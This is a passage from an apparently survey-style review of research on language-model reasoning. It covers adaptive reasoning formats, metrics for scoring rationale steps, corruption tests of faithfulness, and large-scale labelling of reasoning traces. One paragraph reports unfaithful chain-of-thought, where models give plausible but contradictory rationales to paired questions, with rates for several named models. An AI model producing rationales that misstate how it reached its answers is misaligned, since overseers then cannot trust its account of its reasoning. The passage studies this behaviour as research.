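ADaPT's advantage over the coin was much smaller on tests unlike its training questions, which Li and colleagues had taken from CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and MATH. Its choices beat the coin by 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and did no better than the coin on OlympiadBench, which has much harder mathematics. ARM's least familiar test was BIG-Bench Hard, which includes puzzles about symbols and rules. ARM's choices added about 2 points there, but it scored 5.5 points lower than when it always used the long format, its largest such loss on any test.

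Other studies report good accuracy on new tasks, which is weaker evidence that a model chooses formats well. ARM2 matched plain GRPO on six tests outside its training data while using 77% fewer tokens. On one of these, GPQA Diamond, ARM2 scored 32.8% with 820 tokens and the plain GRPO model scored 32.7% with 3,569. But the model that had only been fine-tuned scored 32.2% with 84 tokens, and guessing would give about 25%. Reasoning hardly improved this model's accuracy on such questions, so it was easy to leave out without lowering the score, and ARM2 could have left out more. Question-free fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro from 40.0% to 53.2%, compared with 43.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the model's reasoning carried over to other subjects, but not necessarily its ability to choose when to reason.

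Kim and colleagues claim most directly that learning to choose a format on mathematics alone carries over to science and code. This is plausible, since the model's uncertainty about a question could be a similar signal in any subject. But science and code, like mathematics, have answers that a program or an answer key can check, and nearly all of these methods need such answers for their rewards. Li and colleagues note that they did not test long documents or interactive tasks. An agent that works over many turns also has to choose repeatedly. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trains an agent to choose at every turn between a written rationale and a fixed block of hidden computation, so it can write rationales only on the turns that need them.

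## Scoring rationales for precision and consistency

Most of the training methods above reward a model only for its final answer, but a right answer can follow invalid steps, as it did in the small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of scoring methods, cites the ProcessBench benchmark, in which 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with an invalid trace. Checking a rationale or training on it therefore requires scoring the steps themselves.

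### What there is to score

A rectangular garden measures 12 m by 8 m. A path 1 m wide runs along the inside of all four edges, and lawn fills the rest. Grass seed costs £2 per square metre of lawn, plus £5 for delivery. What is the total? A person solving this might list five key steps, meaning those that a solution needs. The lawn is 10 m long, it is 6 m wide, its area is 60 m², the seed costs £120, and the total is £125. Suppose a model writes:

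> 1. The path takes 1 m off each end, so the lawn is 10 m long.
> 2. The whole garden covers 12 × 8 = 96 m².
> 3. The lawn covers 60 m².
> 4. The path therefore covers 96 − 60 = 46 m².
> 5. Seed for the lawn costs 60 × 2 = £120.
> 6. With delivery, the total is 120 + 5 = £125.

The answer is right, but step 4 is wrong (the path covers 36 m²) and the model never gives the lawn's width.

| Score | Formula | Here |
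|---|---|---|
| Step precision | correct steps / all steps | 5/6 = 83% |
| Recall | key steps present / all key steps | 4/5 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 82% |
| Relevance | steps that help to solve the problem / all steps | 4/6 = 67% |
| Coherence | steps whose inputs appear earlier / all steps | 5/6 = 83% |

F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. A rationale consisting of one correct step would have a precision of 100%, but if it covered only one of the five key steps, its recall would be 20% and its F1 would be 33%.

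Relevance is lower than precision because nothing depends on steps 2 and 4. Step 3 fails on coherence because it needs a width that no earlier step provides. It is still valid in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense, because a reader can deduce it from the question. Other researchers define a coherent step as one that follows logically from earlier steps, and by that definition step 4 fails too. Lee and Hockenmaier call judgements of coherence inherently subjective. Their example is the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which is labelled as a necessary step in one dataset and as unnecessary in another.

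Consistency can also concern the answer. A rationale and its answer disagree if the steps lead to £125 but the model then replies £120. To measure agreement between runs, researchers ask the same question *K* times and count the pairs of runs that give the same answer:

agreement = matching pairs / (*K*(*K* − 1) / 2)

If three runs produce the answers £125, £125 and £120, one of the three pairs matches, so the agreement is 33%. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 100%.

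### Comparing sentences automatically

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an early set of 18 automatic scores designed to detect nine types of error, including bad arithmetic, repetition and missing steps. The method treats a rationale as a list of steps, usually one sentence each.

Many of the scores use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To see whether a step *h* keeps to the question, the program compares it with every sentence *s* of the question and takes the closest match:

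alignment = (1 + max cos(*h*, *s*)) / 2

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the alignment is at most 1. Averaging it over the steps gives a score for the whole rationale. Other scores use a language model to measure how predictable the text is. For consistency between steps, a classifier estimates the probability that one step contradicts another, and the program uses the worst pair:

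consistency = 1 − max *p*(contradiction)

If the classifier gives one pair a probability of 0.9, the rationale scores 0.1 however well the other steps fit together.

Five expert annotators labelled errors in model-written rationales from five datasets. Golovneva and colleagues compared these labels with the scores using Somers' D, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1. When the researchers had inserted the errors, the best scores reached a D above 0.9 on four of six datasets. On model-written rationales for GSM8K, the best score reached 0.64, and the contradiction scores reached only 0.35. All these figures overstate typical performance, since each is the highest across all the error types.

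The scores also have no fixed scale. A threshold that identified repetition in one dataset would have flagged almost every rationale in another, including those without repetition. The scores can rank similar rationales, but a developer who wanted to reject bad ones would need a new threshold for each kind of task.

### Matching steps to a reference

Detecting a missing step with embeddings requires something to compare the rationale with. In *MME-CoT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a reference for each of 837 reasoning questions about images. GPT-4o drafted a solution from each question and its answer. Annotators then reduced the draft to its key steps, or wrote their own solution if the draft was poor, and added any alternative methods. The references contain 3,865 key steps in total, some of which describe the image.

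GPT-4o also does the scoring. For recall, it checks whether each key step appears in the response. If a question has several solutions, the program uses the one that best matches the response. For precision, GPT-4o splits the response into steps and sorts them into inferences, image descriptions and background information, which does not count toward the score. An inference or description is correct if it matches a key step or if GPT-4o otherwise judges it correct.

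| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 92.0% | 49.3% | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| QVQ-72B | 80.2% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 77.3% | 44.2% | 56.2% | 38.6% |
| Mulberry | 59.1% | 17.8% | 27.4% | 18.6% |

Every model was much more precise than complete. A precision of 92% would look excellent by itself, but Kimi's rationales contained only half of the key steps. (Its figures come from a sample of 150 questions.)

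Jiang and colleagues conclude that models with long rationales sometimes skip needed steps, because QVQ and a similar model, Virgo, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o but had lower recall. The differences are too small to show much. QVQ led GPT-4o by 0.4 points in accuracy and trailed it by 0.7 in recall. GPT-4o's recall may also have benefited from its role in the scoring, since it drafted many of the key steps and judged the matches. People decided the final reference steps, but GPT-4o's matching mistakes can still lower the score of the model being tested.

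The paper's relevance scores are also easy to misread, because Jiang and colleagues rescale them to make differences between models easier to see. They subtract 0.8 from the share of relevant steps and divide the result by 0.2. GPT-4o's score of 92.0% and QVQ's 83.7% therefore correspond to relevant-step shares of 98.4% and 96.7%.

### Judging each step by what came before

A judge that reads a whole solution may be influenced by how it turns out. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called CaSE, in which a language model judges step *k* from only the question and steps 1 to *k* − 1. It judges relevance and coherence separately. A step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and helps solve it, and coherent if it follows from the earlier steps.

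To test the method, the team cut 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems into steps. Three experts in mathematics teaching labelled every step in each set. These results show how well two language models agreed with the experts on GSM8K, with macro-F1 in brackets:

| Judge and aspect | Sees whole solution | Sees earlier steps only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance | 89.7% (73.3) | 91.5% (73.7) |
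| GPT-4o, coherence | 91.2% (75.9) | 90.3% (77.2) |
| GPT-4o, correctness | 90.3% (74.5) | 92.7% (78.8) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, relevance | 89.6% (52.3) | 87.8% (58.8) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, coherence | 83.9% (49.8) | 85.5% (61.1) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, correctness | 59.2% (41.9) | 85.6% (63.6) |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding good steps and one for finding bad steps. It matters here because most steps are good. If 90% of steps were relevant, a judge that approved every step would agree with the experts 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 47. GPT-4o's score in the 70s means it was useful but often wrong about the bad steps. Hiding the later steps helped the small judge a lot and GPT-4o only slightly.

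Hiding the later steps can also remove information that a judge needs. In the garden example, someone who has read only steps 1 and 2 could reasonably think that the model will subtract the path from the whole garden. Only those later steps show that it never uses the 96 m².

Do and colleagues found that relevance and coherence were associated with success even when a solution contained an error. In a sample of only about 50 flawed GSM8K solutions, 52% of those in which every step was relevant and coherent reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. The researchers also used CaSE to pick training data. From 159,000 solutions written by Gemini, they kept 1,000 in which every step passed. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these got 36.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, two problems more than the 30.0% it got when trained on a well-known set of 1,000 chosen from the same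 collection by other rules.

### Contradictions and repeated runs

Contradiction detection is cheaper because it needs no reference and only a small classifier. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, cut each response at its full stops and compare each sentence with the next. For a response of *n* sentences, the score is

local coherence = 1 − contradictions / (*n* − 1)

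The garden rationale would probably score a perfect 1. Its wrong subtraction is inside a single step, and no step denies its neighbour.

Şenol and colleagues scored seven models on four benchmarks, which gave 28 pairs of coherence and accuracy scores. The two were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). Phi-2, a small model, had the highest coherence (0.86) and the lowest accuracy (43%), while DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest coherence (0.76) and an accuracy of 72%. The researchers take this as a sign that coherence adds information that accuracy misses. But a random score would also be uncorrelated with accuracy, so only a comparison with human labels can show whether the coherence score is informative. They cite a study by Becerra-Monsalve and colleagues in which scores of this type had a correlation of at most 0.45 with human judgements.

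Şenol and colleagues also measured agreement over three runs. They first compared the full text of the responses, so "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as a disagreement, and models that varied their wording scored close to zero. They then changed the program to extract and compare only the answers.

Extraction can still go wrong. On StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no, Llama 3.1 70B had an agreement of 28.7%. At least two of any three yes-or-no answers must match, so agreement among such answers cannot fall below 33%. Some responses must therefore have lacked an answer that the program could read, and the score partly measures how the model formatted its replies.

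### Testing a rationale with follow-up questions

Another way to test a rationale is to see what else it can answer. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, use this idea to choose training data for multiple-choice questions. Their method, CREST, works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 rationales for each question and gives an answer based on each one.
2. With the same rationale in front of it, the model answers a follow-up question about every option, such as whether option B is correct.
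3. The researchers keep a rationale for fine-tuning if it led to the right original answer and to no more than *t* wrong follow-up answers.
4. They then train the model on pairs of rationales, to make the one with the better results more likely.

A rationale that names the right option but gives no reason to reject the others tends to fail some follow-up questions. CREST does not split the rationale into steps, so it does not have to decide where each step ends. Its score mixes consistency with correctness, because a follow-up answer counts only if it is right.

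| Training of Llama 3 8B | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales with right answers | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Also filtered by follow-up questions | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Filtered, then trained on pairs | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers only, without rationales | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |

Filtering raised accuracy by about 1 or 2 points, although it left less data to train on. On ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked when the filter allowed two wrong follow-up answers, rather than at its strictest setting. The full version of CREST scored 1 to 2 points higher than an earlier method that also taught the model to prefer some rationales over others but judged them only by the original answer. That method scored 67.8%, 80.0% and 80.3%.

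On ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admissions tests, training on the answers alone did much better than any of these methods, so a developer who needed only answers to such questions would have no reason to use CREST. However, GPT-4o rated CREST's rationales as more logically correct than those from simple answer filtering, with an average rating of 3.51 compared with 3.17 on 100 ReClor questions. People did not rate the rationales in that comparison.

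### How layout changes the score

Most of these scores depend on where the steps begin and end, so layout can change them. A one-sentence response has no neighbouring pairs, so Şenol and colleagues give it a coherence of 1 by convention, though they acknowledge that it may contain no reasoning. A model that answers "£125" without explanation therefore scores higher on coherence than one that explains its answer but makes a single slip.

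Their rule of splitting at full stops suits prose. Neither the Python program for the pens problem in the first section nor the JSON record contains a full stop, so each would count as one step and score 1, even if one line contradicted the next. Starting a new step at every line would suit the program but might cut a wrapped sentence in half. Lee and Hockenmaier add that models learn formatting such as blank lines between steps from their training data, so even a fixed rule can produce steps of different sizes for different models.

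Long traces cause the opposite problem. In the long trace for the pens problem, the model writes "The answer is £21" and then corrects it to £18. The first answer lowers precision and contradicts the conclusion. Because ROSCOE's consistency score depends on the worst pair, it could be close to 0 even when the model has already fixed its mistake and the final answer is right.

Longer rationales are also more likely to be wrongly flagged, because they contain more pairs of steps. Six steps form 15 pairs, while 100 steps form 4,950. If the classifier wrongly reported a contradiction in one of every thousand pairs, at random, it would report at least one in 1.5% of flawless six-step rationales and in 99% of flawless hundred-step ones. Comparing only neighbouring steps and averaging the results, as Şenol and colleagues do, avoids this effect but misses contradictions between distant steps.

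Jiang and colleagues score corrections separately. A reflection, such as a passage that begins with "Wait", is valid if it correctly identifies a mistake or confirms a result in a new way. They found that 62% of QVQ's reflections were valid, and 72% of Kimi's. The most common type of invalid reflection replaced one wrong conclusion with another. In others, the model proposed a new approach without trying it, repeated itself, or abandoned a correct conclusion. But a model that never reflects gets 100% by default, so this measure can't be used to rank it against models that do. A fairer comparison would at least report abandoned steps separately from those that the answer depends on. The share of failed steps in a trace is also informative.

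### Correct steps and faithful steps

None of these scores measures whether a rationale is faithful to the model's internal process, although some are described as measuring faithfulness. ROSCOE has a "faithfulness" score for how closely the steps match the question, and Jiang and colleagues describe precision as a measure of faithfulness. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish these uses of the term from faithfulness to the internal process.

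A rationale can be correct without being faithful, for example if a model retrieves a memorised answer and then writes a textbook derivation. If the model made the mistake it wrote down when producing its answer, the rationale is faithful even though it is wrong.

Unfaithful rationales occur in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, gave models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, so a scorer who saw only one of the two rationales might find nothing wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 5.3%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue more generally that rationales can mislead and that a trustworthy explanation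 needs more than a rationale.

### Corrupting a step and watching the answer

If an answer depends on a rationale, damaging the rationale should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several tests based on this principle in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one example, the question asks for 5!, and the rationale is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 followed by the product, 120. In the "early answering" test, they cut the rationale off after the first line and ask for the answer. In the "adding mistakes" test, they change the product to 100 and let the model continue. If the model still answers 120, it did not rely on the changed line.

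A further test replaces the whole rationale with filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version with a single "..." and scores it as

*F* = 1 if the answer changes, 0 if it stays the same

where 1 counts as faithful. This shows whether the model needed the rationale's text, but not whether each step was an accurate account.

Lanham and colleagues found that the model's reliance on its rationale varied greatly between tasks and was only weakly related to how much the rationale improved accuracy. Reliance was highest on AQuA and LogiQA, perhaps because the model could not do those tasks without written steps.

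Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the role of difficulty in a larger experiment. They took correct rationales by Gemma 2 9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue, which produced 21,238 continuations. In the table, an error counts as spreading if the model then gives a wrong answer.

| Task | Model's usual accuracy | Errors that spread |
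|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers also used different types of error on these tasks. They changed numbers and operations on GSM8K, and on the other two they inserted statements such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They therefore swapped the two types. The task mattered far more than the type of error, as inserted statements spread in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while changed numbers spread in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard.

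When an error did not spread, the reason is harder to determine. The model may have ignored the altered step, which would suggest that it did not rely on the rationale, or it may have noticed and corrected the mistake, which would suggest careful reading. Jia and Mu used a language model to distinguish these cases, but the share it classed as ignored ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations always agreed on whether an error had spread, and their labels matched the paper's 96% of the time. The spreading rates are therefore fairly reliable, but a low rate does not prove that a model disregards its own rationale.

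### The last line of the rationale

Other corruption tests give the model a complete rationale with one part altered, then ask for the answer. Rationales in GSM8K and MATH usually end by stating the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this final line can account for most of the effect.

Garcia altered each third of the GSM8K rationales in turn, for example by adding one to every number. Altering the first or middle third left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B at about 97%, but altering the last third lowered it to 21%. Most of this drop came from changing the stated answer, since altering the last third also turns "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25". When Garcia removed that sentence and left all the reasoning in place, altering the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76.

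A second experiment crossed right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong closing lines. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Reasoning | Closing line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

When the rationale's last line was wrong, correct reasoning still raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger, so the models did not simply copy that line. The reasoning made little difference to accuracy when the last line was correct.

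The effect was weaker in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 0% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 39% and Qwen2.5-32B 94%. The comparison is not quite even because the 7B model got a more forceful wrong ending than the other two. Garcia did not test the much larger current commercial models.

The part of a rationale that most affects accuracy can also vary. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose rationales define quantities at the start and do not restate the answer at the end. Altering the first third lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini from 80% to 3%, while altering the last third lowered it only to 70%. He and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling the sentences of a finished rationale did no harm. Closing lines may help to explain this result, because if one of those sentences stated the answer, shuffling would have left it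 intact.

Jia and Mu's test is less prone to this problem because it deletes the rest of the rationale, including the closing line. However, some of their inserted statements named a wrong answer, which could have had a similar effect on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

Garcia's results concern how a model reads a finished rationale, and a model writing its own may behave differently. Fewer than 5% of the answers in Garcia's tests were settled early in the writing. By contrast, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity and found that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before writing any rationale. The type of question may explain the difference. Without a rationale, Qwen2.5-3B solved only 6% of Garcia's GSM8K problems, so it could seldom have determined the answer in advance.

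Garcia recommends three checks for any corruption test: asking the question without a rationale to make sure that the model needs one, recording where the rationale states its answer, and altering every position instead of only one. The replacement text also needs checking. In one version, Garcia replaced the closing line with a sentence that ended "Let me verify this computation", and Qwen2.5-7B gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign.

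## Observing reasoning traces at scale

Step precision scores measure whether the steps of a rationale are correct. Other studies record what each step does, such as planning, calculating or checking, and look for patterns across thousands of traces. They cover many more models and tasks than experiments that alter traces, but most of them only observe the traces.

### From text to data

The long trace for the pens problem, in which the model corrects its answer from £21 to £18, shows how much depends on the method.

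A researcher first has to split the trace into segments. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) starts a new segment at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me double-check". This list would split the pens trace only once, at "Wait", so the discovery of the mistake, a new solution and two comparisons would all fall in the second segment and share one label.

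*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats every sentence as a segment. This rule is easy to apply, but one sentence can serve two functions. For example, "7 + 14 = 21, no better" is both a calculation and a judgement.

In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) have a language model start a new segment whenever the kind of thinking changes. The segments follow the meaning of the text, but their boundaries depend on the model's judgement. Two people labelled 1,633 of these segments and agreed closely with the model's labels, but this did not test where the model had placed the boundaries. One of the researchers reviewed the boundaries in 50 samples.

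Language models also assign the labels, because the traces are too numerous for people to read. Feng and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick to classify each segment as progress or as review, which covers checking, restating and going back. They compared its labels with their own on 30 traces. It rarely classified progress as review, but it classified 16% of the review text as progress, so its labels understate how much of the traces is review.

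Li, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to label sentences, and it agreed with people on 86% of 7,067 sentences. Its most common error was labelling analysis as calculation, which it did for 16% of the sentences that people labelled as analysis. Such errors matter more when researchers study transitions, such as exploration followed by checking, because both labels have to be right. If the errors were independent, both labels would be right in about 74% of neighbouring pairs.

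A graph also records which steps depend on which. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into code for a diagram, with an arrow wherever one step used information from another. Claude also coloured the attempts that the model had abandoned. This gives the measure at the centre of their study:

failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps

Suppose the diagram for the pens trace has seven steps: the problem, the price per pen, four combinations of packs and single pens, and the answer. Buying three packs is clearly a failed attempt, so the fraction of failed steps is 1/7, or 14%. But the model also rejected buying one pack and buying none. If Claude coloured those steps as failed too, the fraction would be 3/7, or 43%.

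All of Claude's diagrams compiled without errors, which shows that the code was valid but not that the diagrams were accurate. Similarly, a "failed" step is one that was abandoned, not necessarily one that was wrong, so a trace that follows a single mistaken idea to the end can have a failed-step fraction of zero.

### Comparing traces for the same question

Hard questions lead to longer traces and more wrong answers, so comparing traces from different questions would make length look harmful even if it had no effect. Feng and colleagues avoided this by having each of ten models answer every question 16 times. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. The questions were 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

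The researchers calculated how far each trace's length, or another feature, was above or below the average for its question. They did the same for correctness, scoring a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and then correlated the two differences. If the 16 traces for a question average 10,000 characters and ten are right, a correct trace of 8,000 characters is 2,000 characters below average in length and 0.375 above average in correctness. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong drop out of the analysis, so the results cover only questions it solved some of the time.

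In most of the models, longer traces and traces with a larger share of review were less likely to reach a correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review was associated with correct answers. The failed-step fraction gave the most consistent results. A higher fraction was associated with wrong answers in all ten models, in both mathematics and science, and the correlation was clearest on the harder mathematics problems. The position of the first failed step made little difference.

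Comparing attempts at the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation for the link between abandoned approaches and wrong answers, but something else could still cause both. For example, a model might misread the question in one of its 16 attempts, abandon several approaches because none of them fits, and then give a wrong answer. In that case, training the model to avoid abandoning approaches would not make it more accurate, because it would still misread the question.

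### Choosing traces and deleting dead ends

Feng and colleagues ran two follow-ups that they describe as tests of causality. In the first, they had each model answer every question 64 times and picked the answer whose trace had the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random pick. Picking the shortest trace, or the one with the least review, usually helped less.

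This shows that the fraction is useful for choosing an answer, but not that dead ends cause wrong answers, because the researchers did not change any trace. If misreadings caused both the dead ends and the wrong answers, choosing traces with few dead ends would still raise accuracy by avoiding the misreadings. The practical benefit is also hard to judge, because the comparison did not include a majority vote over the same 64 answers, which needs no diagrams.

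The second follow-up did change the traces. The researchers took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b and found the first and last abandoned branch in each. They cut the trace off at the end of the branch and had the model continue from there, eight times. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

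| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Like the altered training traces of Li, Cao and colleagues, this is an intervention, so it supports a causal claim about these particular traces. The model was less likely to recover when the failed branch was in its context. In three of the four rows, replacing the branch with a summary worked nearly as well as deleting it, which suggests that the full text of the failed attempt hindered recovery more than the information that it had failed.

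It is harder to conclude that dead ends are harmful in general, because the researchers used only traces that ended in a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success before it tries an approach, and the attempt changes that chance to 70% or 30%, equally often. The attempt does no harm on average, but most failed traces will come from the 30% group, so the average chance of success after the attempt in failed traces is 42%. Deleting the attempt from those traces would therefore seem to raise accuracy by 8 points, about as much as in the first and third rows of the table. Deleting branches from traces with right answers as well would show how much of the gain comes from this selection. Some abandoned attempts presumably help, by ruling out an approach or turning up a fact that the model uses later.

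### Labels from theories of human thinking

Other researchers have borrowed their labels from studies of people. In the 1980s, the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld analysed recordings of students and mathematicians who thought aloud while solving problems. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring, in which solvers assess their progress. Li, Fan and colleagues added an eighth label for stating the answer and applied the full set to 410,991 sentences that 15 models had written about 100 olympiad-level problems.

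The reasoning models' traces had a common structure. They began mostly with reading, analysis and planning. Calculation peaked in the middle, and verification increased towards the end. This pattern broadly held in every branch of mathematics, although verification took up 20% of the tokens in geometry and 11% in applied mathematics.

The clearest contrast was between reasoning models and ordinary ones. Qwen3-32B can work either way, so it makes a good comparison:

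| Share of tokens (Qwen3-32B) | With a reasoning trace | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing | 25.6% | 13.0% |
| Implementing | 36.9% | 65.8% |
| Exploring | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| Verifying | 10.5% | 3.4% |

Reasoning models also differ in how much of their traces they devote to each activity. On 50 easy problems from GSM8K, Qwen3-32B spent 56% of its trace on verification and DeepSeek-R1 only 8%. Training a model to write shorter traces can change these proportions too. Three such methods cut the traces of a small R1 model from about 9,900 tokens to between 2,400 and 5,300. Two of them reduced verification more than most other activities, while the third stayed closer to the original proportions.

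Li, Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 500 traces from five reasoning models to see which patterns were associated with right answers. Spending a large share of the trace on exploration was the strongest sign of a wrong answer. However, exploration was associated with right answers when monitoring or analysis followed it, and with wrong ones when verification or the final answer came directly after. The researchers suggest that in successful traces, the reasoning model assesses a tentative idea before relying on it.

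This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on failed steps. Each model wrote only one trace per problem, so the researchers could not rule out problem difficulty as the explanation, as Feng and colleagues did. They also fitted their statistical model to only 500 traces with 75 candidate features, so another sample might well have produced a different ranking.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues labelled traces from seven reasoning models on 3,138 mathematics problems using Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. They found a similar progression, in which most models started by recalling and interpreting the question, then applied procedures, and evaluated their results towards the end.

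Phi-4-reasoning was an exception, with 28% of its steps labelled as remembering, more than twice the share in most other models. The researchers read some of its traces and found that it often ended by repeating its answer and the format it was going to use. The labels therefore made a habit in how it presents answers look like a difference in how it reasons. Phi-4-reasoning does not stand out in the figures of Li, Fan and colleagues, who counted tokens instead of steps and so gave short repetitions little weight.

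The Bloom labels were only slightly useful for predicting which answers were right. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested this on 9,132 mathematics traces, half of which had right answers. Predictions based on length alone were correct 62.3% of the time, and adding the shares of the six levels and the transitions between them raised this to 63.1%. The labels more clearly improved how well the predictions ranked right traces above wrong ones, raising the score from 0.61 to 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. Length remained the strongest single predictor, and longer traces were more often wrong.

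### Graphs of claims that a program can check

The graphs of Feng and colleagues show which attempts a model abandoned but not which of its steps were true. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) built graphs that record whether each step was true. They used logic puzzles, mainly Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees on a grid. Language models extracted every claim from a trace, such as that a certain cell must be empty, and identified the earlier claims each one followed from. The puzzle program then checked each claim.

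The program makes the check reliable, but the arrows between claims still depend on a language model. The researchers inspected 200 of the model's inferences and found 75.5% fully correct, counting an inference as wrong if even one premise was missing.

They used the graphs to measure how focused a trace is. Imagine pouring an equal amount of water into every claim that does not follow from another. At each claim, the water divides equally among the claims that follow from it. The more evenly it ends up spread over the whole graph, the less focused the reasoning. The score is

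η = (log *V* − *H*) / (log *V* − log *C*)

where *V* is the number of claims in the trace, *C* is the smallest number needed to state the solution, and *H* is the entropy of the flow, a measure of how widely it spreads. Suppose a trace makes 100 claims and the solution needs 10. If the water is spread evenly over all 100 claims, η is 0. If it is spread over only 10, η is 1, and over about 32 it is 0.5.

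Accuracy can hide differences in how directly a model reasons. Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle in two traces, one with a fairly direct series of deductions and the other with many side branches. Length was not a good indicator of the difference either, as η had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). In long traces, the model used most of the extra tokens to check a solution it had already found.

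More focused traces also contained a larger share of true claims, but the correlation was modest (0.33 to 0.37). The number of claims was a stronger predictor, and traces with more claims tended to have a smaller share of true ones (a correlation of −0.67). Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since harder puzzles produce larger graphs and more errors. They designed η to cancel the effect of size, but they did not compare traces puzzle by puzzle, as Feng and colleagues did question by question. Difficulty could therefore still explain part of the link between focus and accuracy.

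Traces that repeated earlier claims more often were slightly more focused, perhaps because restating the main constraints keeps the model from straying. Feng and colleagues counted restatements as review, which was associated with wrong answers in most of the models they studied. The first false claim came earlier in failed Tents traces than in successful ones. This is consistent with the finding that the timing of the first failed step hardly mattered, because a model can abandon a true line of reasoning or continue a false one.

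### People and models on the same problems

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025; substantially revised November 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 192,212 traces from 18 models, although one of the 18 is a collection of image-based traces that researchers partly wrote from templates and refined with language models. GPT-4.1 marked where each trace showed any of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as picking out relevant details, breaking a problem into parts, or judging one's own abilities.

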